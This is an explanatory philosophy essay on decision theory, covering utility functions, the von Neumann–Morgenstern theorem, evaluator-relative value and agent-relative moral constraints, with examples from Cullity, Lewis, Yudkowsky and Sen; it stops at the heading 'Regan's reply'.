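# Whether value is relative to an evaluator, and whether acting takes more than a utility function

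## What a utility function says about an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. It began in the seventeenth century with Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat on how to split the stakes of an interrupted game. Economists later made it their standard model of individual behaviour. Philosophers use it to judge people's actions and to infer their beliefs and desires from those actions. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns numbers to possible outcomes according to how someone ranks them. Philosophers disagree about whose ranking the numbers describe, whether one person can have several rankings at once, and how a ranking leads to an act.

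An outcome is a way things could turn out, described as fully as the evaluation requires. "Ann goes to Cardiff" may be enough for one purpose, while another needs "Ann goes to Cardiff, it rains, and her sister comes too". An evaluator is whoever or whatever ranks outcomes. In most of decision theory the evaluator is also the agent, the one who acts, but it need not be. A preference is a comparison, so preferring Cardiff to Bangkok means ranking Cardiff higher. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the evaluator ranks it higher.

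The word "utility" has a misleading history. Broome (1991) recalls in *Utility* that Jeremy Bentham used it to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. In the modern theory, utilities are instead numbers that represent a ranking, so someone who ranks her own ruin above her neighbour's success also has a utility function.

Numbers that record only the order of outcomes aren't enough to compare gambles. Suppose one coin toss gives outcomes with utilities 2 or 4, and another gives outcomes with utilities 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if only the order matters, we can use 10 instead of 5 for the top outcome, and then the second toss is better, with an average of 5. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the "ordinalists", concluded that we should stop talking about how much utility something has. A textbook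 chapter, *Preference*, treats this as a serious threat to the whole idea of maximising expected utility, since there would be no quantity to take the expectation of. Frank Ramsey answered the threat in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did so again in a simpler form in 1944, by looking at how people choose between gambles.

### From lotteries to numbers

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Ann ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. To measure how close Bangkok is to the top, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. This equals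 the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. She must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that has an equal chance of holding tea or milk. If she chooses the coffee, her preference for coffee over milk is stronger than her preference for tea over coffee. Her choice shows this without her having to estimate the strength of either preference.

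There is an obvious worry about this. The method seems to assume that Ann values lotteries at their expected utility, and why should she? The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she ranks one above the other or ranks them level.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
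- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she ranks a lottery giving B with probability *p* and otherwise C at least as high as one giving A with probability *p* and otherwise C.

Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. (The proof also needs her to treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall odds. The textbook chapter counts this as a fifth axiom.)

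Ann's holidays illustrate the idea of the proof. Continuity guarantees that every outcome between the worst and the best matches some lottery over those two, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Suppose Ann has an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, she can swap Bangkok for its matching lottery, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, without loss. She then has a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility. So Ann should prefer a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, because 0.4 is more than 0.375.

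The usual defence of the transitivity axiom is the money pump. Someone who would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A ends up where she began, but poorer. The continuity axiom looks false to people who say they would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for ten dollars, but most of them would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

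The economist Maurice Allais raised a harder problem for independence. In his example, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer the gamble, which is now a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.01*u*($0) + 0.33*u*($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Yet few people who choose this way feel that they have made a mistake. The theorem therefore does not justify assuming that everyone has a utility function, since the preferences of some apparently sensible people do not meet its conditions.

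Completeness is just as open to doubt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called it a hypothesis and thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equal. A section below covers such incomplete preferences.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, but they rarely are outside games of chance. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that sufficiently orderly preferences between ordinary acts determine both a utility function and a set of degrees of belief. A decision rule then says how an agent should combine the two, and the rival rules are discussed later.

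### What the numbers leave out

The zero and the unit of Ann's scale were arbitrary. She could have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would then be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, if *u* represents her preferences over lotteries, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function represents them by its expectation. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive linear transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the warmer day twice as warm. Ratios between differences stay the same when the scale changes. Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as it is below Cardiff on every such scale.

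This freedom is harmless with one evaluator, but with two it makes adding their utilities meaningless. For example, Ann and Ben are planning a holiday together. Ben likes Bangkok best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Cardiff and a coin flip between the other two.

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ann, rescaled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 | 5 |
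| Cardiff | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

With the original numbers, Bangkok has the higher total. If we multiply each of Ann's numbers by four and add one, Cardiff does, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 assumes something substantive about people that the theorem doesn't support. Two people could agree on every ranking, lotteries included, even if the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in a footnote that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different individuals. The mathematics also provides no basis for comparing two utility functions that belong to the same person.

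The numbers also don't measure what is good for Ann. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames much confusion on economists who use "utility" both for a representation of preferences and for a person's wellbeing. If the theorem's utility also measured wellbeing, then one hour of a worthwhile activity for certain would be as good for someone as an even chance of two hours or none. This might be true, and Broome allows that it has a theoretical defence, but it is not obvious and does not follow from the axioms. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could just as well use the square of the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe people as maximising the expected value of the square root of that new scale. The behaviour would be the same. The standard scale is convenient for describing choice under risk, but the theorem gives no other reason to prefer it.

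### A summary of choices or a state behind them

This leaves open what kind of fact about Ann makes the ranking hers. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views. Behaviourists hold that preferences and utilities only redescribe patterns in what people choose, while mentalists hold that they are psychological states that help explain those choices and are as real as electrons and just as hard to observe directly.

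Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces behaviourism in economics to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to rid the subject of utility and work from observable choices alone. His successors restored utility. They showed that anyone whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if maximising some utility function, and they found ways to construct one from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict others. On this reading, a utility function is a compact summary of choices and can be very useful.

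Beck raises two objections to the view that preferring something is just choosing it. First, if Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado, her choice does not show that she likes wasabi, so nobody can infer her preferences from her choices without knowing her beliefs. Second, preferences could not explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only "she chose it because she chose it".

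The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended the behaviourist reading with an example. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a single consistent ranking, a theorist must describe the options very specifically, such as coffee on a quiet day or tea before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people form attitudes to such specific options before they choose. She also values a theory that applies whatever goes on inside the agent. Beck replies that functionalism has the same advantage, because functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects and leave open what plays that causal role. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, places functionalism between the extremes. On this view, utility is psychologically real, but what it is depends at least partly on its role in preference.

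Thoma's example of the coffee drinker suggests that the tidy utility function in the theorem is often the theorist's construction, even when the agent has real wants behind it. But the objection about explanation seems decisive for anyone who wants utility to explain a choice, though someone who only wants to predict the choice can ignore it.

How we interpret preference also affects whether the axioms hold. If preference is choice, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person faced with two options will end up with one of them. But she may not have judged how they compare, so completeness can fail if preference is a judgement.

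A utility function can also fit the behaviour of a system that doesn't explicitly contain one. In *Utility Functions*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum wiki, Lauren (often wrong), Multicore and colleagues expect this fit in capable systems generally, because removing exploitable errors should push behaviour towards the pattern in the theorem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Either way, a function's fit with an agent's behaviour is not by itself evidence that the agent uses that function.

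A utility function can be read as a summary of an agent's choices or as a state in the agent. A summary matches the choices by construction but does not produce them. A state in the agent can cause choices, so it makes sense to ask whether it is enough to produce them on its own. The formal theory suggests that it is not, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts the utility function as only one of three components of expected utility theory.

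Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects the purely behavioural account and builds on "considered" preferences, which people show in their attitudes as well as their conduct. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his objection that views of this kind start a regress. When what a person does conflicts with what she says she prefers, she must decide which to endorse, and she has no considered preference with which to make that new decision.

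Three questions remain. Does an outcome have value by itself, or only relative to an evaluator? When utility functions within one person or system conflict, does each belong to a separate part, or sub-agent? And is a utility function enough to produce a choice, or does choosing also require a part that decides? If value is relative to an evaluator, two opposed rankings of the same outcomes can both be correct, and finding both in one person is some reason to look for two evaluators. If there are two, their utilities have no common unit, so adding them can't determine what the person does until something sets how to convert one scale to the other. Whatever sets that conversion may be the part that decides.

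## Value as a function of evaluator and outcome

Old pulp science-fiction magazines often had a bug-eyed monster on the cover, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines an artist named Fred defending such a cover. Fred says the monster naturally prefers human women to its own kind because, though an alien, it is intelligent enough to see that women have soft skin instead of slimy scales.

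A function takes one or more inputs, called arguments, and returns an output. Sexiness is a two-place function whose arguments are an admirer and an object of admiration. Fred treats it as a one-place function of the object alone, so he thinks that a monster with other tastes would have a fact about women wrong. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is on the left or right side of the road without specifying the direction of travel.

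The relational claim about value has the same form. It holds that value is a function V(*e*, *o*) of an evaluator *e* and an outcome *o*, rather than a function V(*o*) of the outcome alone. The notation alone commits us to little, because we can write any one-place function as a two-place function that ignores its first argument. Someone who thinks that value belongs to outcomes alone can therefore accept V(*e*, *o*), as long as changing *e* never changes the result. The substantive claim is that changing *e* sometimes reverses the ranking of two outcomes, and that neither evaluator is mistaken.

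Without that last condition, the claim would be a truism, since everyone knows that people rank outcomes differently. Value is evaluator-relative only if two different rankings can both be correct. (Amartya Sen brought this idea into ethics as "evaluator relativity", and Mark Schroeder has challenged its defenders to say what "good relative to" means, as the next section explains.)

In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity (2015) describes a case in which a woman's daughter and a man's son compete for a job, and the daughter gets it. It makes sense for the mother to celebrate and for the father to be disappointed. If a bystander asks which parent is correct, we should reject the question, just as we would if asked whether the draw pile between two card players facing each other is really on the left or the right.

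Cullity changes the example to address the possible objection that the parents are judging different things, the daughter's success and the son's failure. In the new version, the children apply for different, equally good jobs and both succeed. Each parent can see that two good things have happened, but it still makes sense for each to celebrate one more than the other.

Cullity explains "makes sense" through the idea of a fitting response. Praise is a fitting response to a praiseworthy act, as desire is to a desirable thing. Whether a response is fitting sometimes depends on who is responding. A plate of oysters is desirable only for someone who will enjoy it, whereas Nelson Mandela's achievement is praiseworthy whoever is praising it. If this is right, the first argument of V affects the value of some outcomes but not others.

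### Jones, Smith and the two boys

Suppose a volunteer tutor has one free hour and can help either Tommy or John. Jones is Tommy's uncle and Smith is John's. Neither man will teach, so they are evaluators, not agents. The table gives V for each man and each outcome.

| | The tutor helps Tommy | The tutor helps John |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 3 | 1 |
| Smith | 1 | 2 |

If we fix the first argument at Jones, we get a one-place function, V_Jones, which assigns 3 to helping Tommy and 1 to helping John. If we fix it at Smith, we get V_Smith, which assigns 1 to helping Tommy and 2 to helping John. Programmers call this step currying. In the same way, if we give the addition function the number 2, we get a function that adds 2 to any number.

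Jones ranks helping Tommy higher and Smith ranks helping John higher. This would be a contradiction if one function had to satisfy both

f(Tommy) > f(John) and f(John) > f(Tommy).

But V_Jones and V_Smith are different functions, and the first inequality is true of V_Jones while the second is true of V_Smith. The conflict appears only if we drop the names and write V(Tommy) for both men's values. Then V(Tommy) would have to equal both 3 and 1, which is impossible because a function gives only one output for each input.

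We could try adding the rows to get a one-place function, but the two men's scales, like Ann's and Ben's, have no common unit.

Once we fix the evaluator, the result is objective. Yudkowsky calls Fred's function Sexiness_20934 and supposes that we can define it by curves, skin texture, clothing and so on, without mentioning Fred. The woman on the cover scores 5 on it, but only 0.01 on the monster's function, Sexiness_72546, on which a slime mould scores 3. The monster would also get 5 if it calculated her score on Fred's function, but it doesn't use that function to decide whom to carry off. Likewise, Smith can agree that V_Jones is higher for Tommy and still hope that the tutor picks John.

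### Four claims that resemble this one

"Good for" also has a second place, but a beneficiary fills it, not an evaluator. Jones and Smith can agree on how good an hour's tuition would be for Tommy and still rank the outcomes differently. Jones can also rank the lesson first without benefiting from it. Cullity lists three ordinary meanings of "good for" a person: it benefits him, it serves his purposes, or it is good in his opinion. A mother who thinks her daughter's success is good need not mean any of these. As *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* explains, a theory on which everyone should pursue what is best for themselves is a kind of egoism. A theory on which everyone should pursue what is best relative to them might require Jones to spend his savings on Tommy.

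Subjectivists hold that attitudes make things valuable. Cullity's example of a depressed parent shows how this differs from the relational claim. Her illness leaves her unmoved by her daughter's success, but the success is still worth celebrating for her in a way that it isn't for a stranger, which is why we count her lack of response as an impairment. The value is relative to her even though she lacks the attitude. Value could also depend on attitudes without being relative to an evaluator. If one outcome were better than another whenever most people preferred it, attitudes would make outcomes valuable, but the correct ranking would be the same for everyone. The depressed parent also shows how V can differ from a utility function, since her illness changes how she ranks outcomes but may not change the correct ranking for her.

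Relativists about truth think that the same judgement can be true for one person and false for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses a version called "appraiser-relativism". On this view, "What Hitler did was wrong" could be true when one person judges it and false when another does. By contrast, the relational claim "It is better relative to Jones that the tutor helps Tommy" is true whoever says it, including Smith. A reader commenting on *2-Place and 1-Place Words* complains that people bring up apparent paradoxes like Fred's "with great glee" when they argue for relativism. But the paradox disappears once we write in the missing argument, and truth stays the same for everyone.

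An agent-relative reason is a reason for action whose underlying principle refers back to the person who has it, such as the principle that you have a reason to do whatever would give you pleasure. If the principle were instead that you have a reason to do whatever would give someone pleasure, the reason would be agent-neutral. Relative value doesn't require an agent at all, since Cullity's two parents are only watching. Someone can also believe in agent-relative reasons without believing in relative value. If I have promised to collect you from work, I have a reason to do so that other people lack. It doesn't follow that I should rank the outcomes differently from anyone else, unless every reason for action is a reason to bring about something better. According to the encyclopedia entry, T. M. Scanlon has argued at length that some reasons are not of this kind.

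### Whether the value varies or the thing valued

We can describe Jones and Smith in two ways. If we say that Jones wants Tommy to get the lesson and Smith wants John to get it, they have different functions. If we say that both men want the same thing, which each would express as "my nephew gets the lesson", they have the same function, and only the reference of "my" varies.

In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, Skalse (2018) says that an agent optimises a utility function over states of the world if it pushes its environment towards states to which the function assigns higher numbers. He imagines two copies of a program in a shared environment, each with the goal of gaining resources. Each copy pushes towards states in which it has the resources itself, so the two optimise different functions even though their code is identical.

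Robert Miles replied to Skalse that the goal in the code isn't really a function of world states, because words like "I" and "me" don't refer to anything until we say which copy is running. Another reader, Vaniver, compared the copies to two clones who each want dollars in their own wallet and so fight over them. He doubted that the argument extends beyond agents that can refer to themselves. Chris van Merwijk thought it does, since two identical worms in different places will have different utility functions without any explicit self-reference. Another reader, philh, objected that, on Skalse's definitions, the worms would be optimising the same function through different actions.

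Van Merwijk and philh each seem right about some cases. Two identical thermostats in different rooms push towards different states of the world, one in which the first room is warm and one in which the second is. Neither contains anything that means "I", because the wiring determines which room it heats. But two identical robots that pick up litter wherever they find it push towards the same state of the world, even from different places. Location therefore gives two copies different functions only when their goal concerns something that differs between locations, such as the room around the device or the contents of its own wallet.

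Miles's remark suggests a different kind of input for the function. W. V. Quine had considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Suppose an outcome contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. We can't say whether our cat wants this outcome until we know which of the two it would be. Quine suggested marking a point in the outcome, such as the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland, though he did not finally adopt this approach. The cat then wants the outcomes in which the marked cat is on a roof. An outcome with an individual and a time marked in it is called a centred outcome.

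The philosopher David Lewis generalised the idea in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), which argues that we should understand all beliefs and desires as being about the person who has them. To want to be healthy is to want to have a certain property, and even the wish for a better world is a wish to have the property of living in one. Desires can also depend on where the person is in time. Lewis looked forward to finishing graduate admissions for the year, sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over". He would be pleased that the work was now behind him, not merely that it took place on certain dates, since he already knew the dates while he was doing it.

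Centred outcomes let us replace many functions with one. Suppose every evaluator *e* has a separate function V_*e* over plain outcomes. We can define a single function U over centred outcomes by

U(*o*, *e*) = V_*e*(*o*),

where (*o*, *e*) is outcome *o* with *e* marked in it. (If preferences change over time, *e* stands for a person at a time.) To recover Jones's function, we mark Jones in every outcome and read off the values. The single function therefore keeps everything that was in the separate ones. In this example we can even state U without using anyone's name. Smith's numbers were 1 and 2, and if we double them and subtract 1, they become 1 and 3 and represent the same preferences. Both men's values then follow a single rule: a centred outcome has value 3 if the marked man's nephew gets the lesson, and 1 if he doesn't.

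Lewis thinks that decision theory changes "very little" when we make this replacement. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities to centred outcomes and combines them as before. But the centred version can handle choices that the plain version can't. In an example Lewis adapts from the philosopher John Perry, a man named Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering in a library. He has learned that there are two such men, one in the library at Stanford and the other in the Widener Library. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener, and he doesn't know which man he is.

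| What the two men do | Lingens is the Stanford man | Lingens is the Widener man |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | Good | Good |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | Bad | Bad |
| Both go up | Bad | Good |

Each row is one plain outcome. In the first and last rows, whether the outcome is good for Lingens's purposes depends on who he is, so no function of plain outcomes can give it the right value. Centred outcomes avoid this problem. If getting out has utility 1, staying lost has utility 0, and Lingens is 70 per cent confident that he is at Stanford, then going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has 0.3.

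*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* uses a different example to argue that outcomes can differ in value merely because of how they appear to the agent. You and several other people have won free groceries, but only one prize is left. You are rich, so you judge that it would be better for the woman in the next queue to have it. Then you realise that you have been looking at yourself in a mirror. Until then, you ranked her getting the prize above your getting it, although these were the same event. This example is less convincing than Lewis's because your ranking depended on the false belief that there were two people, whereas Lingens has no false beliefs. He knows what is in both libraries, and the only thing he doesn't know is which man he is.

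Unlike the separate functions, the single function also compares being Jones while Tommy gets the lesson with being Smith while John gets it. Nothing in either man's preferences determines how those two compare. But someone like Lingens, who doesn't know who he is, needs such comparisons, and his preferences between gambles about who he is can settle them. Lewis also imagines two gods who know everything about their world and want exactly that world, though neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts. Neither cares which of the two he is. If one of them did want to be on the tallest mountain, he would have an additional desire, but not for any further fact about the world.

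These comparisons matter for one reply to Skalse. A reader called cousin_it argued that very intelligent copies would not fight because, before observing anything, each would replace its selfish goal with a weighted sum of all the copies' goals, with weights given by its chance of being each copy. Suppose one copy could seize 10 units of resources from the other but would use up 2 of them in doing so. Under its selfish function, this is a gain of 8. If it had given each copy a weight of one half, the new function would count it as a loss of 1 (half of the 8 gained minus half of the 10 lost). The sum makes sense here because the copies share a program, and that program's preferences about which copy to be can supply the common unit that Ann and Ben lacked.

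Skalse answered that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if they would lose less by enforcing an agreement than by fighting. If so, cousin_it's argument implies that we should rarely expect to find two very intelligent agents with different utility functions. Van Merwijk added that a copy might be unaware of the others, or unable to change its goal until after it had made observations. In any case, the proposal depends on Skalse's main point, because the copies have something to merge only if their original utility functions differ.

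Schwarz, in *Centred propositions and agent-relative value*, thinks the centred description is the right one for ethics. Suppose Alice has promised to dance with Bob, but Bob has promised not to dance with her. If value attaches to plain outcomes, their dancing together must be better relative to Alice and worse relative to Bob. Schwarz finds this unattractive, because a moral theory that tells both of them to keep their promises requires the same thing of everyone. He would say that the property of keeping one's promise is valuable, without relativising its value to anybody. Alice would have this property if they danced, but Bob would not.

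Either description can represent how each evaluator ranks the outcomes, so the mathematics doesn't determine whether the value or the thing valued varies. But we can ask what an evaluator would want if he learned something new about himself. Suppose Jones learns that a hospital mixed up two babies and that John is really his nephew. If he now wants John to have the lesson, he and Smith valued the same centred outcome all along. If he still favours Tommy because he admires Tommy's talent, he and Smith have different values in a deeper sense. Fred and the monster also differ in this deeper sense, because Fred's function depends on curves and skin texture and would give the slime mould a low score whoever used it. Schwarz's description therefore suits promises and family ties very well, but it doesn't show that all differences in value are of this kind.

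### What is left to disagree about

The relational claim seems to make disagreement about value impossible. Jones says it would be better if the tutor helped Tommy, and Smith says it would be better if she helped John. If each is talking about his own function, both are right, and each can accept what the other says. But people who argue about what is better usually think they are contradicting each other.

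This result is welcome in the case of the parents whose children wanted the same job, since the parents don't contradict each other. It is harder to accept in other cases. Cullity asks whether the pleasure some people take in violent pornography is good or bad. People who answer differently do seem to disagree, and we can't reconcile them by adding "relative to me" to each answer.

One reply is that people can disagree in attitude without contradicting each other. Jones and Smith want incompatible things, since the tutor has only one hour. The two card players, by contrast, can both be right about the draw pile and have nothing left to argue over. Disagreement in attitude also explains why sharing a desire may not end a quarrel. Lewis describes a madman named Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson agrees in one sense with Hume, who also believed that he himself was Hume, and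 in another sense with a gullible psychiatrist who believes that Heimson is Hume. Jones and Smith agree only in the first sense, because each wants his own nephew to have the lesson. To end their quarrel, they would have to agree in the second sense, by wanting the same boy to have it.

But incompatible desires are not enough for a disagreement. Two runners in a race both want to win, and they can't both win, yet we wouldn't normally say they disagree about anything. So the reply explains why people with different values come into conflict, but not why they should think each other mistaken.

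Some philosophers hold that a value judgement only expresses an attitude, rather than describing anything. They could try to find the disagreement in the attitudes expressed, but those attitudes are hard to identify if value is relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* raises this problem for egoism, the theory that each person should bring about what is best for that person. Someone who accepts egoism isn't just expressing approval of acts that benefit himself, since the theory applies to everyone. Similarly, if Jones thinks that every uncle should favour his own nephew, the attitude he expresses supports Smith's preference for John as much as Jones's own preference for Tommy.

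A second reply gives "good" a fixed reference. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. We can treat "water" as a function that takes a planet and returns the clear liquid in its lakes, which is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Or we can use "water" to mean only the result for Earth, in which case Twin Earth has no water. "Good" could work in the second way. If "better" refers to the same function whether Jones or Smith says it, then they contradict each other and at least one of them is wrong.

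One candidate is the fittingly impartial spectator in Cullity's account of neutral value. On his view, an outcome is neutrally good if it is good relative to this spectator, meaning that the spectator would fittingly favour it. This puts the spectator in the first place of V for everyone. Suppose that John can barely read and Tommy is near the top of his class. The spectator would presumably favour John. Jones could then admit that it would be better if the tutor helped John and still properly hope that she picks Tommy.

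Cullity has a counterexample to the simpler definition, which calls an outcome neutrally good if it is good relative to everybody. If two runners are equally deserving, a tie might be best from a neutral standpoint. Yet each runner fittingly prefers to win, so the tie isn't best relative to either of them, though an impartial spectator can still prefer it.

Fixing the function that "good" refers to makes disagreement possible again, but only among people who use the word for that function. If the monster uses its word "good" for a different function, it isn't mistaken about ours. Even people who agree to be impartial may not have the same function in mind, since Cullity allows that impartiality may require attention to need in one case and to desert or entitlement in another.

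Jones and Smith can also disagree about the entries in the table. Smith might accept that value is relative to evaluators and still deny that helping Tommy is better relative to Jones. He might think that no uncle should put a small benefit to his own nephew ahead of another boy's chance to learn to read. If Jones thinks an uncle may do this, the two men contradict each other about the value of one outcome relative to one person. Their disagreement is about value as long as V gives the ranking that is correct for Jones. If V only recorded Jones's preferences, Smith could dispute only what Jones prefers. The objection therefore succeeds against the view that all value reduces to each speaker's own preferences, but it fails against a view like Cullity's, on which an evaluator can be wrong about what is good relative to him.

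## Evaluator-relative value in ethics: the argument from constraints

Philosophers who defend relative value usually have in mind people who act, rather than onlookers like the two parents in Cullity's example, because they hope relative value will reconcile two ideas about right and wrong. One is consequentialism, which in its usual form holds that everyone should always do whatever leads to the best outcome. The other is that some acts, such as murder, are wrong even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind. Philosophers call a rule against such an act a constraint.

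The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested the reconciliation in "Rights and Agency" (1982) and defended it in "Evaluator Relativity and Consequential Evaluation" (1983). In *Relativized Rankings* (2020), Hammerton credits Sen with the first form of consequentialism in which the correct ranking of outcomes depends on who is evaluating them. Earlier consequentialists had argued about which things are good but assumed the answer was the same for everyone.

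Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, describes a consequence-based morality as one that assigns each agent a function over outcomes and requires him to maximise it. An evaluator-relative morality might have Jones give more weight to his own children's welfare than to that of Smith's children, and Smith do the reverse. Regan notes that Sen discussed such a theory with apparent favour but never recommended it.

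Sen treats moral valuations as "positional", meaning that they reflect how a state of affairs looks from where the evaluator stands. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Two people who report these different views don't contradict each other, and both can be objectively right. Sen's moral example is Othello, who has killed his wife. *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (Schroeder 2007) quotes Sen asking why this should have the same moral value from the position of Desdemona's husband, lover and killer as it has from an outsider's. The ranking depends on the position, so two evaluators in the same position would share it.

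### Franz, Hans and Jens

In Schroeder's example of a constraint, Franz can stop Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. Many people think he must not do it, even if they would allow him to murder to prevent a million murders.

Consequentialists can easily explain why nobody should murder one person to prevent two accidental deaths, because they can count a murder as worse than two such deaths. This doesn't explain why Franz shouldn't murder, since he would be preventing other murders. They could say that Franz's murders are worse than other people's, but then Hans and Jens should both commit murder if that would stop Franz from doing so. Besides, the same constraint would apply to Hans or Jens if either were in Franz's place.

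Let *f*, *h* and *j* stand for how bad it is for Franz, Hans and Jens to commit a murder. If the badness of several murders adds up, a single ranking that respects the constraint needs all three of these inequalities:

*f* > *h* + *j*

*h* > *f* + *j*

*j* > *f* + *h*

Adding the first two inequalities gives *f* + *h* > *f* + *h* + 2*j*, so *j* must be negative. This means a murder by Jens would have to be a good thing.

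We might blame this result on the assumption that badness adds up, but *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* derives a contradiction from the order of the outcomes alone. Let H be the outcome in which only Hans murders, H&F the outcome in which Hans and Franz both do, and so on, and let ">" mean "is better than". The constraint on Hans requires J&F > H, and the constraint on Jens requires H&F > J. Since an additional murder makes things worse, we also have H > H&F and J > J&F. Putting these together gives

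H > H&F > J > J&F > H,

so H would have to be better than itself.

In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet (2010) gets the same result using a case with two people, neither of whom may kill one person to stop the other from killing two. He also considers the idea that every such killing is infinitely bad. On that view, a million killings would be no worse than one, and someone in Franz's place might as well choose at random.

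A more promising way to keep a single ranking is to treat Franz's murder as worse than either of the other two because he would commit it to prevent two murders. Cullity points out that a neutral ranking could count such preventive acts as more than twice as bad as ordinary ones. But suppose I have decided to torture one person to stop other people from torturing two, and you can prevent me. On this ranking you ought to do so, although there would then be two victims instead of one. People who believe in constraints usually think that I shouldn't torture anyone and that you shouldn't intervene. Hammerton has a different objection. Suppose I can make sure either that I don't kill someone out of revenge or that you don't. The constraint requires me to put my own restraint first, but the ranking gives me no reason to, because neither killing would be preventive.

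If each man has his own ranking, the contradiction disappears. The numbers in this table show how bad each murder might be relative to each man.

| | Franz murders | Hans murders | Jens murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to Franz | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative to Hans | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Relative to Jens | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the three inequalities now applies to a different row, where it becomes 3 > 1 + 1, which is true. We can no longer add them, because they concern different functions. Each man does best by his own ranking if he refrains from murder. With these numbers, Franz would still have to murder if that would prevent four murders by others. Raising the 3 raises that threshold, and if a murder he commits is worse relative to him than any number of murders by others, the constraint is absolute.

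The same method covers duties to family. In an example of Hammerton's, a snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two other children. His only dose of antivenom would save either his daughter or both of the others. If her death is worse relative to him than the other two deaths, he should save her.

Some constraints also require rankings that change over time. Hammerton describes Raskolnikov, who knows he will murder several people within days unless he murders one person now. If all his murders are equally bad relative to him, he should kill now. Anyone who thinks he still must not kill now needs a separate ranking for each person at each time.

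### Regan's reply

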